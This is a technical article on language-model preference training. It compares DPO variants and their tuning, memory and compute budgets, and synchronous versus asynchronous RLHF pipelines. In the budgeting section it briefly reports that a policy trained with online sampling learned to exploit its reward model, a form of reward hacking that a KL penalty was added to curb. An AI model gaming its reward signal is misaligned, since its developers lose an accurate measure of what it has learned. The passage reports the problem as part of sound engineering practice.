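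Developers should also check which version of a loss their software uses. For instance, Raheja and Pochhi write SLiC-HF as a hinge on βh, with a reference model that the original does not have. Their version gives the example pair a loss of 0.7 instead of 3.

### What later losses change

IPO (identity preference optimisation) deals with labels that look more certain than they are. If 73 percent of many labels for one pair favoured the same response, DPO's loss would be lowest at βh = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. But most datasets contain one label per pair, which looks like unanimous agreement. The loss then keeps falling as h grows, and nothing in the formula tells the policy to stop. IPO replaces the logistic curve with the squared distance from a fixed target:

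loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target is 5, and training lowers h if it exceeds that. When the share of labels favouring y_w is η, the best h is 2η − 1 times the target, so the best h is finite even when the labels are unanimous. Agarwal and colleagues use the form (βh − 1)², whose target is 1/β, so a value of β chosen for one version can't be reused unchanged in the other.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) is meant for unpaired data, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. It borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Its loss has one form for good responses and another for bad ones:

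good: λ_w × (1 − σ(β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − βz))

bad: λ_l × (1 − σ(βz − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))))

Here z estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. The weights λ_w and λ_l let the developer compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) does without a reference model and without a separate SFT stage. It uses the typical token probability p = exp(log π(y) / n) and compares the odds, p / (1 − p), of the two responses:

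loss = −log p_w − λ log σ(log(p_w / (1 − p_w)) − log(p_l / (1 − p_l)))

The first term is fine-tuning on the better response, averaged over its tokens.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also omits the reference model and aims to reduce length bias, the tendency of preference training to produce ever longer answers. It compares average log-probabilities, as RRHF does, but uses DPO's logistic curve and adds a target margin γ:

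loss = −log σ(β log p_w − β log p_l − γ)

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, propose a compromise called LN-DPO, which keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

loss = −log σ((β/n_w) log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − (β/n_l) log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))

Some researchers argue that dividing by the reference probability partly corrects for length, but that DPO's implicit reward still varies more for long responses. Length-normalised losses need a larger β because they average over tokens, and averages are much smaller than sums. Ahrabian and colleagues searched β values from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO).

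| Loss | Need behind it | Main change from DPO | Reference model? | Loss on the example pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Overconfident labels | A fixed target for h | Yes | 4 |
| KTO | Unpaired data | A separate loss for each response | Yes | 0.45 (better) and 0.48 (worse) |
| ORPO | No reference model or separate SFT stage | Odds, plus fine-tuning on the better response | No | 0.14 (preference term only) |
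| SimPO | Length bias; no reference model | Average log-probabilities and a margin | No | 0.07 |

The last column assumes β = 0.1 for IPO and KTO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO. For KTO, it also assumes z = 0 and both weights equal to 1. Loss values cannot be compared across formulas, but each shows how much the model still has to learn from the pair under that formula. ORPO and SimPO use per-token probabilities, so they leave little to learn. Under IPO, h is still 2 below its target.

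New losses can also bring more settings to tune. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes a loss with none, lists one for IPO, two each for SLiC-HF and SimPO, and three for KTO.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

Ahrabian and colleagues criticise the common practice of searching broadly for the best version of a new loss, then comparing it with a baseline fixed at default settings. Tuning every loss or holding everything else constant makes the comparison fairer.

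Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses in the same two-stage pipeline, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. The choice of loss made little difference when they trained a 3B Llama model to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model's summary beat the reference summary in 90 to 93 percent of comparisons for seven of the losses and 87 percent for the eighth.

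The losses performed differently on an 8B Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied prompts with AI-judged responses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scored between 19.0 and 21.5 percent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, while APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT scored between 13.5 and 17.3 percent. The higher-scoring losses are all pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, as in −log σ(s_w − s_l). The others are pointwise, meaning that they raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected response's score separately, as in −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l). Pairwise losses also scored higher with Mistral 7B. Whether the score used a reference model or odds made no consistent difference.

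Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Adding the same number to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes a pointwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level of scores for each prompt instead of correcting the pairs it still ranks wrongly. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on tasks that are too hard for it, neither type of loss improves it much. This would explain why the gap appeared only on tasks of medium difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, which also scores responses separately.

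In the same experiments, ORPO did worse when trained in a single stage from the pretrained model, which is its main convenience. Trained this way, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2. With a separate SFT stage, followed by the preference term alone, it reached 24.1 percent, about the same as DPO's 23.4 percent. The SFT stage can be small. In a further test, the losses achieved at least 95 percent of their full-data score with 5 to 10 percent of the SFT data.

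To separate the effect of the loss's shape from that of the reference model, Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770M-parameter summarisation model with a logistic or a squared loss, each with and without reference probabilities. With reference probabilities, these losses are DPO and IPO respectively. Both logistic versions improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while both squared versions stayed close to their peak. The squared loss performed slightly but consistently worse without the reference model.

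Their theory links the collapse to the loss's curvature, meaning how sharply it bends around its optimum. They prove a limit on the distance between the learned policy and an ideal one, and this limit loosens as the loss gets flatter. DPO's logistic loss, as a function of βh, has a curvature of 0.25 at zero, but by the end of training h had grown to about 73 and the curvature had dropped to about 0.0007. IPO's squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, and h ended near 5. The experiment covers only one small model and one task. A developer who tests checkpoints regularly could stop a DPO run before it collapses, so IPO is most attractive when such testing is difficult.

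Ahrabian and colleagues compared training losses with a focus on developers who have limited resources for tuning. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on another, using roughly 86,000 GPU-hours to cover many settings. At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed almost equally. A reward model scored SimPO's responses higher than DPO's 51.1 percent of the time, and SimPO's were 23 percent shorter. The losses differed more at ordinary settings. DPO's 75th-percentile run won only 44.3 percent of comparisons with SimPO's, and many DPO runs did not improve on the SFT model. These percentiles depend on the range of settings searched, although the team widened each range until results levelled off or became erratic.

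In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5B Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using DPO and 19 alternatives with five runs each. DPO solved 49.8 percent of the test problems, and no alternative was significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. ORPO scored 53.9 percent, but five runs were too few for a 4-point difference to pass the corrected threshold, so the result does not show that the losses are equivalent.

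SimPO was the only loss to differ significantly, and it scored just 38.2 percent. Its settings probably contributed to the low score. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Ahrabian and colleagues searched values of β between 1.0 and 2.5. To meet the margin at Li's settings, the average log-probability per token must differ by γ/β = 5, which makes the better response's typical token about 150 times as likely as the worse one's. Yet with the same settings, SimPO scored highest on a 7B model, with 85.8 percent to DPO's 83.9. Formatting explains part of that success. SimPO led plain SFT by 9.4 points when answers had to follow a strict format, but by less than 1 point when answers were extracted more leniently.

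For a new project with preference pairs, these results support starting with DPO and switching to LN-DPO or SimPO if answers become too long. KTO makes sense when the data are unpaired, and SimPO when there isn't enough memory for a reference model.

### How much the loss matters beside data and tuning

Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. Li similarly estimates that model size accounts for about 50 percentage points on GSM8K and the loss for about 1. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the 50 points comes from larger models being better before preference training begins, and DPO, IPO and KTO were up to 3.2 points apart in Li's corrected runs at 1.5B. The loss also mattered mainly on the task used for training. Across five methods, including SFT and an online method, scores differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K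 but by only 0.5 on a harder mathematics benchmark and on general reasoning tests.

The quality of the data can easily matter more than the choice between well-tuned losses. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, higher-quality chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7 to 9 points. Tuned DPO and two-stage ORPO were less than 1 point apart on the same benchmark in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models, so this is only a rough comparison.

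Poor tuning can cancel the benefit of preference training. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the DPO loss and varied only β and the learning rate. For a 4B Qwen3 model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best model would be expected to beat the worst 84.5 percent of the time. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, a win rate of 73.3 percent, but the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point.

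Good settings did not transfer reliably across model sizes or datasets. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine combinations on models from 0.6B to 14B. Combinations that did well on chat benchmarks with the two smallest models tended to do badly with the three largest. For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine on Olmo 3's preference data was the worst on UltraFeedback.

The loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide for choosing settings. Picking the settings with the lowest loss led to average results between 0.50 and 0.62, on a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 is the worst. One reason is that the loss depends on β. With the same policy, the example pair has a DPO loss of 0.554 when β = 0.1 and 0.678 when β = 0.01. But even among runs with the same β, a lower loss sometimes went with a worse model.

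Short trial runs on the target model are a better guide than the best settings from a smaller model. After about 30 percent of training, the ranking of settings already had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. For the 4B model, the setting that led at this point also finished first, whereas the best setting for the 1.7B model finished last. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching β and the learning rate together, dropping weak candidates after 20 to 30 percent of training, and comparing the rest on several chat benchmarks. Developers should also check fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning, because the best setting for chat may not be the best for these tests. The 4B model did best on chat with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and best on the fixed tests with 2 × 10⁻⁶. Each setting had only one run, so small differences between the leading candidates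 may be due to chance.

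## Budgeting memory and computation

Hardware needs depend more on whether training is offline or online than on the choice of offline loss. In a table by Zhao and colleagues, where p is the number of parameters in the policy, PPO keeps 4p parameters in memory during training and updates 2p of them at each step, while SLiC-HF keeps p and updates p. The PPO figures describe the summarisation system from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose four models were all the same size.

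The fourfold figure counts only weights. For each trained parameter, the GPUs must also hold a gradient and optimiser state, which together use far more memory than the weight itself. Frozen models need neither, so total memory depends more on how many models are being trained than on how many are loaded.

### A budget for 7 billion parameters

Most developers use a version of Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. Zeng and colleagues describe AdamW, a variant with the same memory needs, as the default for aligning language models. In the usual mixed-precision setup, the GPUs do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, so that small updates don't vanish in rounding. Each trained parameter then takes up 16 bytes:

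- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen. If all the models have this size, the totals are as follows:

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
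| PPO with a separate value model | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| DPO with a live reference model | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO with cached reference log-probabilities, SLiC-HF or RRHF | Policy | None | 112 GB |

PPO needs 2.25 times as much memory as the offline methods that use the least. It requires four 80 GB GPUs before any training data enter memory, while every other method in the table requires two. The value model accounts for 112 GB of the 140 GB difference between PPO and SLiC-HF, and RLOO and GRPO also do without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that dropping the value model frees close to half of a run's memory. In this budget it frees 44 percent. GRPO needs only 25 percent more memory than SLiC-HF,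 so online training can now get most of the memory savings that SLiC-HF achieved in 2023.

The offline methods have low memory totals because they train on a fixed dataset. When Yuan and colleagues sampled responses during RRHF training, the policy learned to exploit the reward model, so they added a KL penalty to prevent this. That version needs a reward model and a reference model alongside the policy, so it requires 140 GB, the same as GRPO.

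The memory ratio between the methods also depends on the sizes of the models. With a 70B policy and 7B reward and value models, PPO needs 1,386 GB, only 24 percent more than the 1,120 GB that SLiC-HF needs. Zhao and colleagues instead used a ranking model much larger than the policy, with 11B parameters against 770M. With mixed-precision Adam, training the ranking model takes 176 GB and training the policy only 12 GB. A developer using this setup therefore needs either hardware that can train the ranking model or a ranking model that somebody else has trained.

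*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) budgets for 32-bit weights, 32-bit gradients and Adam's two averages, which also comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 69.44 GiB for the policy in a GRPO run with Qwen3.5-4B. (A GiB is about 7 percent larger than a GB.) The number format makes more difference to frozen models. TRL, an open-source training library, loads models in 32-bit precision by default, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. A 7B reference model takes 28 GB in that format, compared with 14 GB in 16-bit.

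### Caching the reference log-probabilities

In DPO, both the reference model and the responses stay fixed, so the reference log-probabilities never change. A developer can compute them once, store them with the dataset and remove the reference model from memory. Storing two numbers per pair takes less than 1 MB for 100,000 pairs. PPO and GRPO generate their responses during training, so their reference log-probabilities can't be computed in advance.

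TRL has an option to compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training, which is off by default. This pass can use larger batches than training because it doesn't store activations for a backward pass. The option doesn't work with streamed datasets. It also can't be combined with the TRL feature that periodically moves the reference model towards the policy, since those updates would make the stored values out of date.

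Lambert writes that caching reduces peak memory by 50 percent, but in the 7B budget it saves 14 of 126 GB, or 11 percent. His figure fits the weights alone, because caching leaves one 14 GB copy instead of two. It can also hold for a run that trains only a small set of added weights and keeps a separate reference model. In full training, the policy's gradients and optimiser state are so large that removing the frozen reference model saves a much smaller share of the total.

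A developer who wants to keep the reference model can shrink it instead. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to load it with 8-bit weights, which would reduce the 14 GB to about 7 GB. The 8-bit model's probabilities differ slightly from those of the starting policy, so DPO's h no longer starts at exactly zero.

### Activations and the generation cache

The memory counted so far does not depend on batch size. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, and these grow with the number of tokens. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that activation memory per token grows with the number of layers times the model's width. A model that only runs forward can reuse the same buffers from layer to layer, so its activation memory per token grows only with the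 width. Reward and reference models therefore add little memory beyond their weights, whereas PPO's value model, which is also trained, has to store activations for the backward pass.

Online training also needs memory for generation. While a model writes a response, it stores the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts this cache at 84 MiB for a 1,536-token sequence with Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO's update needs about 2.2 GiB of working memory for the same sequence, or 27 times as much. On a 24 GB GPU, the weights and the generation software leave 5.8 GiB free, which is enough to generate 71 sequences at once but to train on only two.

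The cache grows with the number of responses in progress, and takes 21 GiB when 256 of these sequences are generated at once. A separate generation engine also keeps its own copy of the policy, which adds 14 GB for a 7B model. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes a sleep mode that moves this copy and the cache to CPU memory during updates, though this causes some delay when generation resumes.

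Offline training avoids the generation cache but can need more activation memory per prompt, because its losses compare responses with one another. PPO and GRPO compute each response's advantages before the update begins, so the code can process responses one at a time. Standard DPO processes two together, and RRHF processed six in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. They acknowledge that RRHF uses more GPU resources per prompt than PPO. Even with eight 80 GB GPUs and text cut to 192 tokens, they put at most one prompt on each GPU at a time and accumulated gradients over eight steps to reach a batch of 64.

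DPO can process the two responses in a pair one at a time. *TeleBoost* (2026), which describes preference training for video models, attributes high peak memory use to the usual practice of running one backward pass for the whole pair. This keeps the intermediate results for both responses in memory. DPO's gradient has a separate term for each response, and the two terms share only the factor βσ(−βh). Once this factor has been computed, the backward passes can run one after the other. Computing it requires both log-probabilities, which may take an extra forward pass.

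The output layer's scores can also take up a lot of memory, since there is one for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With 1,024 tokens per response, a vocabulary of 151,000 and 4 bytes per score, they take up 0.62 GB for one response, 1.2 GB for a DPO pair and 3.7 GB for six responses. When Hugging Face computed these scores in chunks during supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B, peak memory fell by about 30 percent on one GPU and by up to 50 percent on four.

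For DPO, TRL supports Liger Kernel, a set of memory-saving routines, but not together with cached reference log-probabilities. Hugging Face says these routines can reduce memory use by 60 percent. With long responses and a large vocabulary, they may well save more memory than caching does by removing the reference model, so each is worth trying.

### Adapters, offloading and sharding

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory needed for training because the developer freezes the original model and trains only small matrices added to its layers. *Cooperative Coevolution* calculates that this lowers the memory for Qwen3.5-4B's weights and training state from 69.44 to 18.55 GiB. The frozen 32-bit weights take up 17.36 GiB of that, leaving 1.19 GiB for the adapters, their gradients and optimiser state.

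Offloading keeps all the trained parameters but moves some data to CPU memory. If the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages go there, each trained parameter takes only 4 bytes on the GPU. The next table applies both techniques to the 7B budget. The LoRA columns assume 16-bit base weights and leave out the adapters, which usually need a small fraction of the base model's memory.

| Method | Full training, optimiser state offloaded | LoRA, separate base models | LoRA, one shared base model |
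|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84 GB | 56 GB | 14 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | 56 GB | 42 GB | 14 GB |
| DPO with a live reference model | 42 GB | 28 GB | 14 GB |
| DPO with cached log-probabilities, SLiC-HF or RRHF | 28 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB |

With offloading, PPO needs three times as much GPU memory as SLiC-HF. With adapters on separate base models, it needs four times as much, the ratio in Zhao and colleagues' table. If all the models share one base, the difference nearly vanishes. The code then switches off the policy's adapter to get the reference probabilities and switches to other adapters for the reward and value models. This requires the reward model to be an adapter on the same SFT model. With a shared base, caching reference log-probabilities saves almost no memory, since the reference model has no weights of its own.

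Sharing one network between the policy and value function is riskier in full training. Adding a value output to the policy would reduce PPO's memory budget from 252 to 140 GB, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* kept the networks separate because value updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Separate adapters avoid this problem because policy and value updates change different weights.

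Sharding divides the weights, gradients and optimiser state among several GPUs. With eight GPUs, PPO's 252 GB become 31.5 GB on each, and SLiC-HF's 112 GB become 14 GB. The ratio stays the same, but the difference shrinks to 17.5 GB per GPU, which may be less than the activations use. Sharding also complicates generation. With ZeRO-3, a widely used sharding system, TRL temporarily gathers the policy's weights on a single GPU before generating, which can exhaust its memory. Users can turn this off, but generation may then be slower. Offline training doesn't have this problem because it generates nothing.

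### Measured memory

Actual runs use far more memory than the weights and optimiser state alone would suggest. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) reports peak memory during GRPO's policy updates on eight 80 GB GPUs:

| Model | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.39 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.62 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.55 GB |

With complete sharding, GRPO's 140 GB would take only 17.5 GB on each GPU. *RAST* (2025) estimates another 12 to 25 GB per GPU for activations and 5 to 8 GB for buffers and other needs. It also counts a value model, which GRPO doesn't have, but that doesn't affect these two estimates. Adding the higher estimates to the 17.5 GB gives about 50 GB, still well below the peak for Qwen2.5-7B. Incomplete sharding or large batches could explain the rest. The parameter count doesn't predict which run needs more memory, since the 8B Llama model needed less than the 7B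 Qwen model.

Offloading doesn't remove these extra needs entirely. *DART-ES* (2026) compares GRPO with an evolution strategy, which tries out random changes to the weights and needs no gradients or optimiser state. The GRPO runs moved the policy's weights, the optimiser state, the reference model and the activations to CPU memory when possible. The evolution strategy still used 21.1 to 51.1 percent less peak memory per GPU than GRPO. The rest of GRPO's peak probably came from what both methods need, such as weights and generation buffers.

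One direct comparison favours DPO more clearly than the budget does. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained with LoRA and used one H100 GPU for each DPO run but four for each GRPO run. This doesn't establish a fourfold difference in requirements, because the paper used different software for the two methods and may have added GPUs for speed as much as for memory. The comparison still shows how much hardware a small team may have to set aside in practice.

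A developer should treat the calculated budget as a minimum. A trial of a few training steps with the longest prompts and responses in the dataset gives a much better estimate of peak memory use. For online training, the trial should include generation as well as an update.

### Counting operations

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6N operations per token. This estimate excludes comparing each token with earlier ones in the attention layers. By Besta and colleagues' formula, those comparisons add about 1 percent at 500 tokens for a typical model of width 4,096, but about 65 percent at 32,000.

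Take a 7B model and a prompt and response of 500 tokens in total. One forward pass costs 7 trillion operations, and a forward and backward pass together cost 21 trillion. If all models have the same size, PPO spends the following on each response:

| Operation | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Generate the response | 7 |
| Score it with the reward model | 7 |
| Compute the reference log-probabilities | 7 |
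| Predict values | 7 |
| Update the policy | 21 |
| Update the value model | 21 |
| Total | 70 |

DPO with a live reference model needs 28 trillion operations per response, 21 trillion for training and 7 trillion for the reference pass. PPO thus needs 2.5 times as many operations per response if both methods use each response once. The PPO runs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* made four optimisation passes over every batch, which raises PPO's total to 196 trillion. RLOO and GRPO need 42 trillion with a single pass.

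Repeated passes over the data also make caching more useful. TRL's default for DPO is three passes, which require 84 trillion operations per response with a live reference model and 70 trillion with cached log-probabilities. With only one pass, caching saves no computation, since the reference model must process each response once either way.

Supervised fine-tuning on one response takes 21 trillion operations, and DPO on a pair takes 56 trillion, or 2.7 times as many. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* estimates the training time on one H100 at 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 hours for DPO, a ratio of 3.0. LoRA and activation recomputation change the exact operation count, but the simple rule's ratio of 2.7 is still close to the paper's estimate.

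### What the rankings cost to prepare

These figures for DPO assume that the ranked pairs already exist. If the developer has to sample new responses, offline training may generate almost as many as PPO does. The sample-and-rank version of SLiC-HF generated between 1.5 and 20 percent fewer summaries than PPO, depending on which of Zhao and colleagues' figures are used. Their table lists 800,000 for SLiC-HF and 1 million for PPO. Their text implies about 985,000 for SLiC-HF, at eight summaries for each of 123,169 posts, but roughly 5 percent of those posts were ones OpenAI had held back for validation. With the 117,000 training posts they report elsewhere, the total is 936,000.

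SLiC-HF could generate its summaries with less computation. All eight summaries of a post come from the same SFT model, so the code can process the post once and reuse the result. This matters for summarisation because the input is much longer than the output. GRPO can do the same for the responses in one group. SLiC-HF's larger advantage is that it can generate the whole dataset in parallel, without waiting for policy updates.

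The 7B example shows how preparation changes the comparison. In this example, each method samples eight responses to a prompt, scores them with a 7B reward model and trains on its data once. The last row shows DPO on a pair that people have already labelled. The figures are in trillions of operations per prompt and exclude savings from reusing the prompt.

| Method | Generation | Scoring | Reference and value passes | Updates | Total |
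|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56 | 56 | 112 | 336 | 560 |
| RLOO or GRPO | 56 | 56 | 56 | 168 | 336 |
| RRHF on all eight responses | 56 | 56 | 0 | 168 | 280 |
| DPO on the best and the worst | 56 | 56 | 14 | 42 | 168 |
| DPO on an existing pair | 0 | 0 | 14 | 42 | 56 |

DPO on new samples takes half as much computation as GRPO, and two thirds of that goes into generating and scoring responses. The saving comes mainly from discarding six of the eight responses before training. Training on more pairs can cancel it. If the policy is updated separately on each of the seven pairs from a tournament, the updates alone take 294 trillion operations, nearly as many as GRPO uses in total. RRHF avoids processing the same response repeatedly by passing each one through the policy once and comparing the resulting log-probabilities.

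Training the ranker takes further computation. For a 7B reward model and 64,000 pairs, the number of human judgments available to Zhao and colleagues, it takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly a sixth of the computation needed for sampling, scoring and DPO training on 100,000 prompts. Online training needs a reward model too, so this computation separates the two routes only if the offline developer uses existing labels. SLiC-HF and the PPO system it was compared with also relied on the same human judgments, which took thousands of hours of labellers' time to collect.

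Running a large ranker can take more computation than training the policy. Zhao and colleagues' ranking model had about 14 times as many parameters as the policy, so seven matches per post take at least as much computation as 100 forward passes of the policy. One round of training on all seven pairs, including the cross-entropy term, takes about as much as 63 forward passes.

Reusing the dataset spreads the computation spent on preparation across several runs. Trying nine combinations of β and learning rate, as Mahadik and colleagues did, requires only one round of generation, scoring and reference passes. In the 7B example, nine DPO runs then take 504 trillion operations per prompt, while nine GRPO runs take 3,024 trillion because each has to generate and score its own responses. GRPO therefore uses six times as much computation as DPO over nine runs, compared with twice as much for a single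 run. This is a substantial advantage for DPO because it is so sensitive to its settings, although a GRPO developer may not need to test as many combinations.

Operation counts understate the time generation takes, because a model has to generate a response one token at a time but can train on all its tokens at once. When Yuan and colleagues sampled responses and trained on them with RRHF, generation accounted for only about 7 percent of the operations by the simple rule, but it took 4 to 6 hours on eight GPUs, as long as the training.

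## Running generation, ranking and training in parallel

Two training methods with the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time. Extra GPUs speed up operations that can run in parallel, but not a chain of steps that each need the previous step's result. Synchronous PPO contains a long chain of this kind. Precomputing the rankings removes generation and ranking from the chain, while newer online systems still generate and rank responses but do so while training runs.

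### The chain of batches in PPO

Synchronous PPO generates each batch with the policy updated on the previous batch, so the GPUs can't start a new batch until the reward model has scored the last one and the optimiser has changed the weights. The PPO summarisation system that Zhao and colleagues compared with SLiC-HF generated about a million summaries in batches of 512, which took about 1,950 consecutive rounds of generation, scoring and updating.

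More hardware shortens a round only up to a point. Since a model generates one token at a time, a round lasts at least as long as it takes to generate the longest response. If that takes 5 seconds, 1,950 rounds need 2.7 hours for generation alone, even with unlimited GPUs. Larger batches would mean fewer rounds, but then the policy either gets fewer updates or gets several updates from samples generated by the same old version.

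In the sample-and-rank version of SLiC-HF, the SFT model writes every summary with its weights fixed. With enough GPUs, it could therefore generate all of the nearly one million summaries at once, within 5 seconds. That would take more GPUs than anyone has, but the work divides evenly among however many are available. Ranking is almost as parallel. A knockout tournament among eight summaries has three rounds, which must run in order because each round needs the previous round's winners, but the ranking model can process all the posts together in each round. The method replaces 1,950 alternations between generation and training with one stage of generation and three of ranking.

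Both methods still update the weights sequentially. But a SLiC-HF update involves no generation, so Zhao and colleagues say it takes about as long as an ordinary fine-tuning step. They infer this advantage from the structure of the two methods and do not compare their running times.

### Preparing the data with a fixed policy

A fixed policy also makes it easier to reuse computation, because the stored result of processing a prompt stays valid throughout generation and can be shared by all the responses to that prompt. In online training, each policy update makes the stored result out of date.

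Responses to the same prompt can share work during the weight updates too. Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, place one copy of the prompt in front of several responses and restrict attention so that each response sees only the prompt and itself. For a prompt of L_p tokens and K responses of L_r tokens each, this reduces the work of comparing tokens in the attention layers to the following fraction:

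(L_p² + K L_r (L_p + L_r)) / (K (L_p + L_r)²)

With a 400-token post and eight 50-token summaries, the fraction is 21 percent. Lu and Luo use the technique for GRPO, but it should work equally well for RRHF and DPO, since their losses also compare responses to the same prompt.

Offline stages can run on separate hardware at different times. Generation produces text, ranking adds labels, and training reads the finished dataset, so the machines don't need a fast connection to each other. A developer can generate on cheap GPUs with just enough memory for the SFT model, buy rankings from an outside service, and reserve expensive GPUs for training. An online system has to repeatedly send new weights (14 GB for a 7B model) to its generating GPUs.

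Failures are also easier to recover from. If a generating machine crashes, the developer loses only its unfinished prompts and can run those again with the same SFT model. If training crashes, it can resume from the last checkpoint and read the same stored data. An online run resumes with newly sampled responses, so it may take a different course unless the system also saved the state of the generators.

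Yuan and colleagues timed RRHF under both arrangements. Offline, sampling and training each took 4 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs. When they sampled during training instead, the run took about 30 hours, roughly three times as long as both offline stages together. Both runs used RRHF, not PPO, so the difference doesn't come from PPO's value model.

Waiting may not explain all of the online run's extra time. RRHF made three passes over the prompts, and if the online run sampled new responses on each pass, it generated three times as many as the offline run. At the offline speed, that would bring the total to between 16 and 24 hours. Interrupting training to generate small batches could account for the remaining hours. Repeating the run with other settings takes only the 4 to 6 hours of training offline, but the full 30 hours online.

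### Faster engines on shared or separate GPUs

Early online training was slow partly because it generated text with libraries built for training, which do this inefficiently. Inference engines such as vLLM manage the attention cache more efficiently and use continuous batching, in which a new response replaces each finished one without waiting for the rest of the batch. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that vLLM was 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's transformers library at generating 128-token responses with a 7B model. For 1,024 longer answers to mathematics problems, transformers took about 60 seconds on four A100s and vLLM took 11.5 seconds on one, which makes vLLM about 21 times as fast per GPU.

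The developer then has to decide where each engine runs. If generation and training share the same GPUs, they take turns, and no GPU waits for another group. But the system must convert the weights between two formats at every switch and find memory for both engines. If the engines have separate GPUs, each can keep its own format and memory, but in synchronous training one group of GPUs always waits for the other.

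This waiting can waste a lot of GPU time. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8B chatbot on eight H100s, one GPU generated responses for 21 seconds per step and the other seven trained for 33 seconds. Running these stages one after the other takes 54 seconds, and leaves the training GPUs idle for 39 percent of that time and the generating GPU idle for 61 percent.

Lu and Luo remove much of this waiting while still training only on responses from the current policy. At the start of each step, their system sends the current weights to the generating GPUs. Each response enters a queue as soon as it is finished and has its reward, and the training GPUs compute its gradient while other responses are still in progress. The training GPUs add up the gradients and change the weights only after the last response has arrived. Since the gradients can be added in any order, the update is the same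 as in synchronous training.

With perfect overlap, a step takes as long as the slower of its two stages. The speedup over running them in sequence is therefore

(T_generate + T_train) / max(T_generate, T_train)

which can't exceed 2 and reaches 2 only when both stages take equally long. For stages of 21 and 33 seconds it is 1.64. In Lu and Luo's tests on mathematics problems, where a rule checked the final answer, throughput rose by a factor of 1.92 for an 8B model and 2.00 for a 7B model. A 32B model gained only 1.28 with a 16,000-token limit and 1.66 with an 8,000-token limit.

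Some waiting remains in this design. The training GPUs are idle until the first response arrives, and near the end of a step they may all wait for a single long response. The generating GPUs can't begin the next batch until the update is complete. Avoiding these pauses requires training on responses from an older policy.

### Asynchronous RLHF

In asynchronous RLHF, generation and training run continuously. While the training GPUs update the policy on batch 1, the generating GPUs produce batch 2 with the weights they have. By the time batch 2 reaches the training GPUs, the policy is one update ahead of the weights that generated it. Noukhovitch and colleagues keep the lag at one update.

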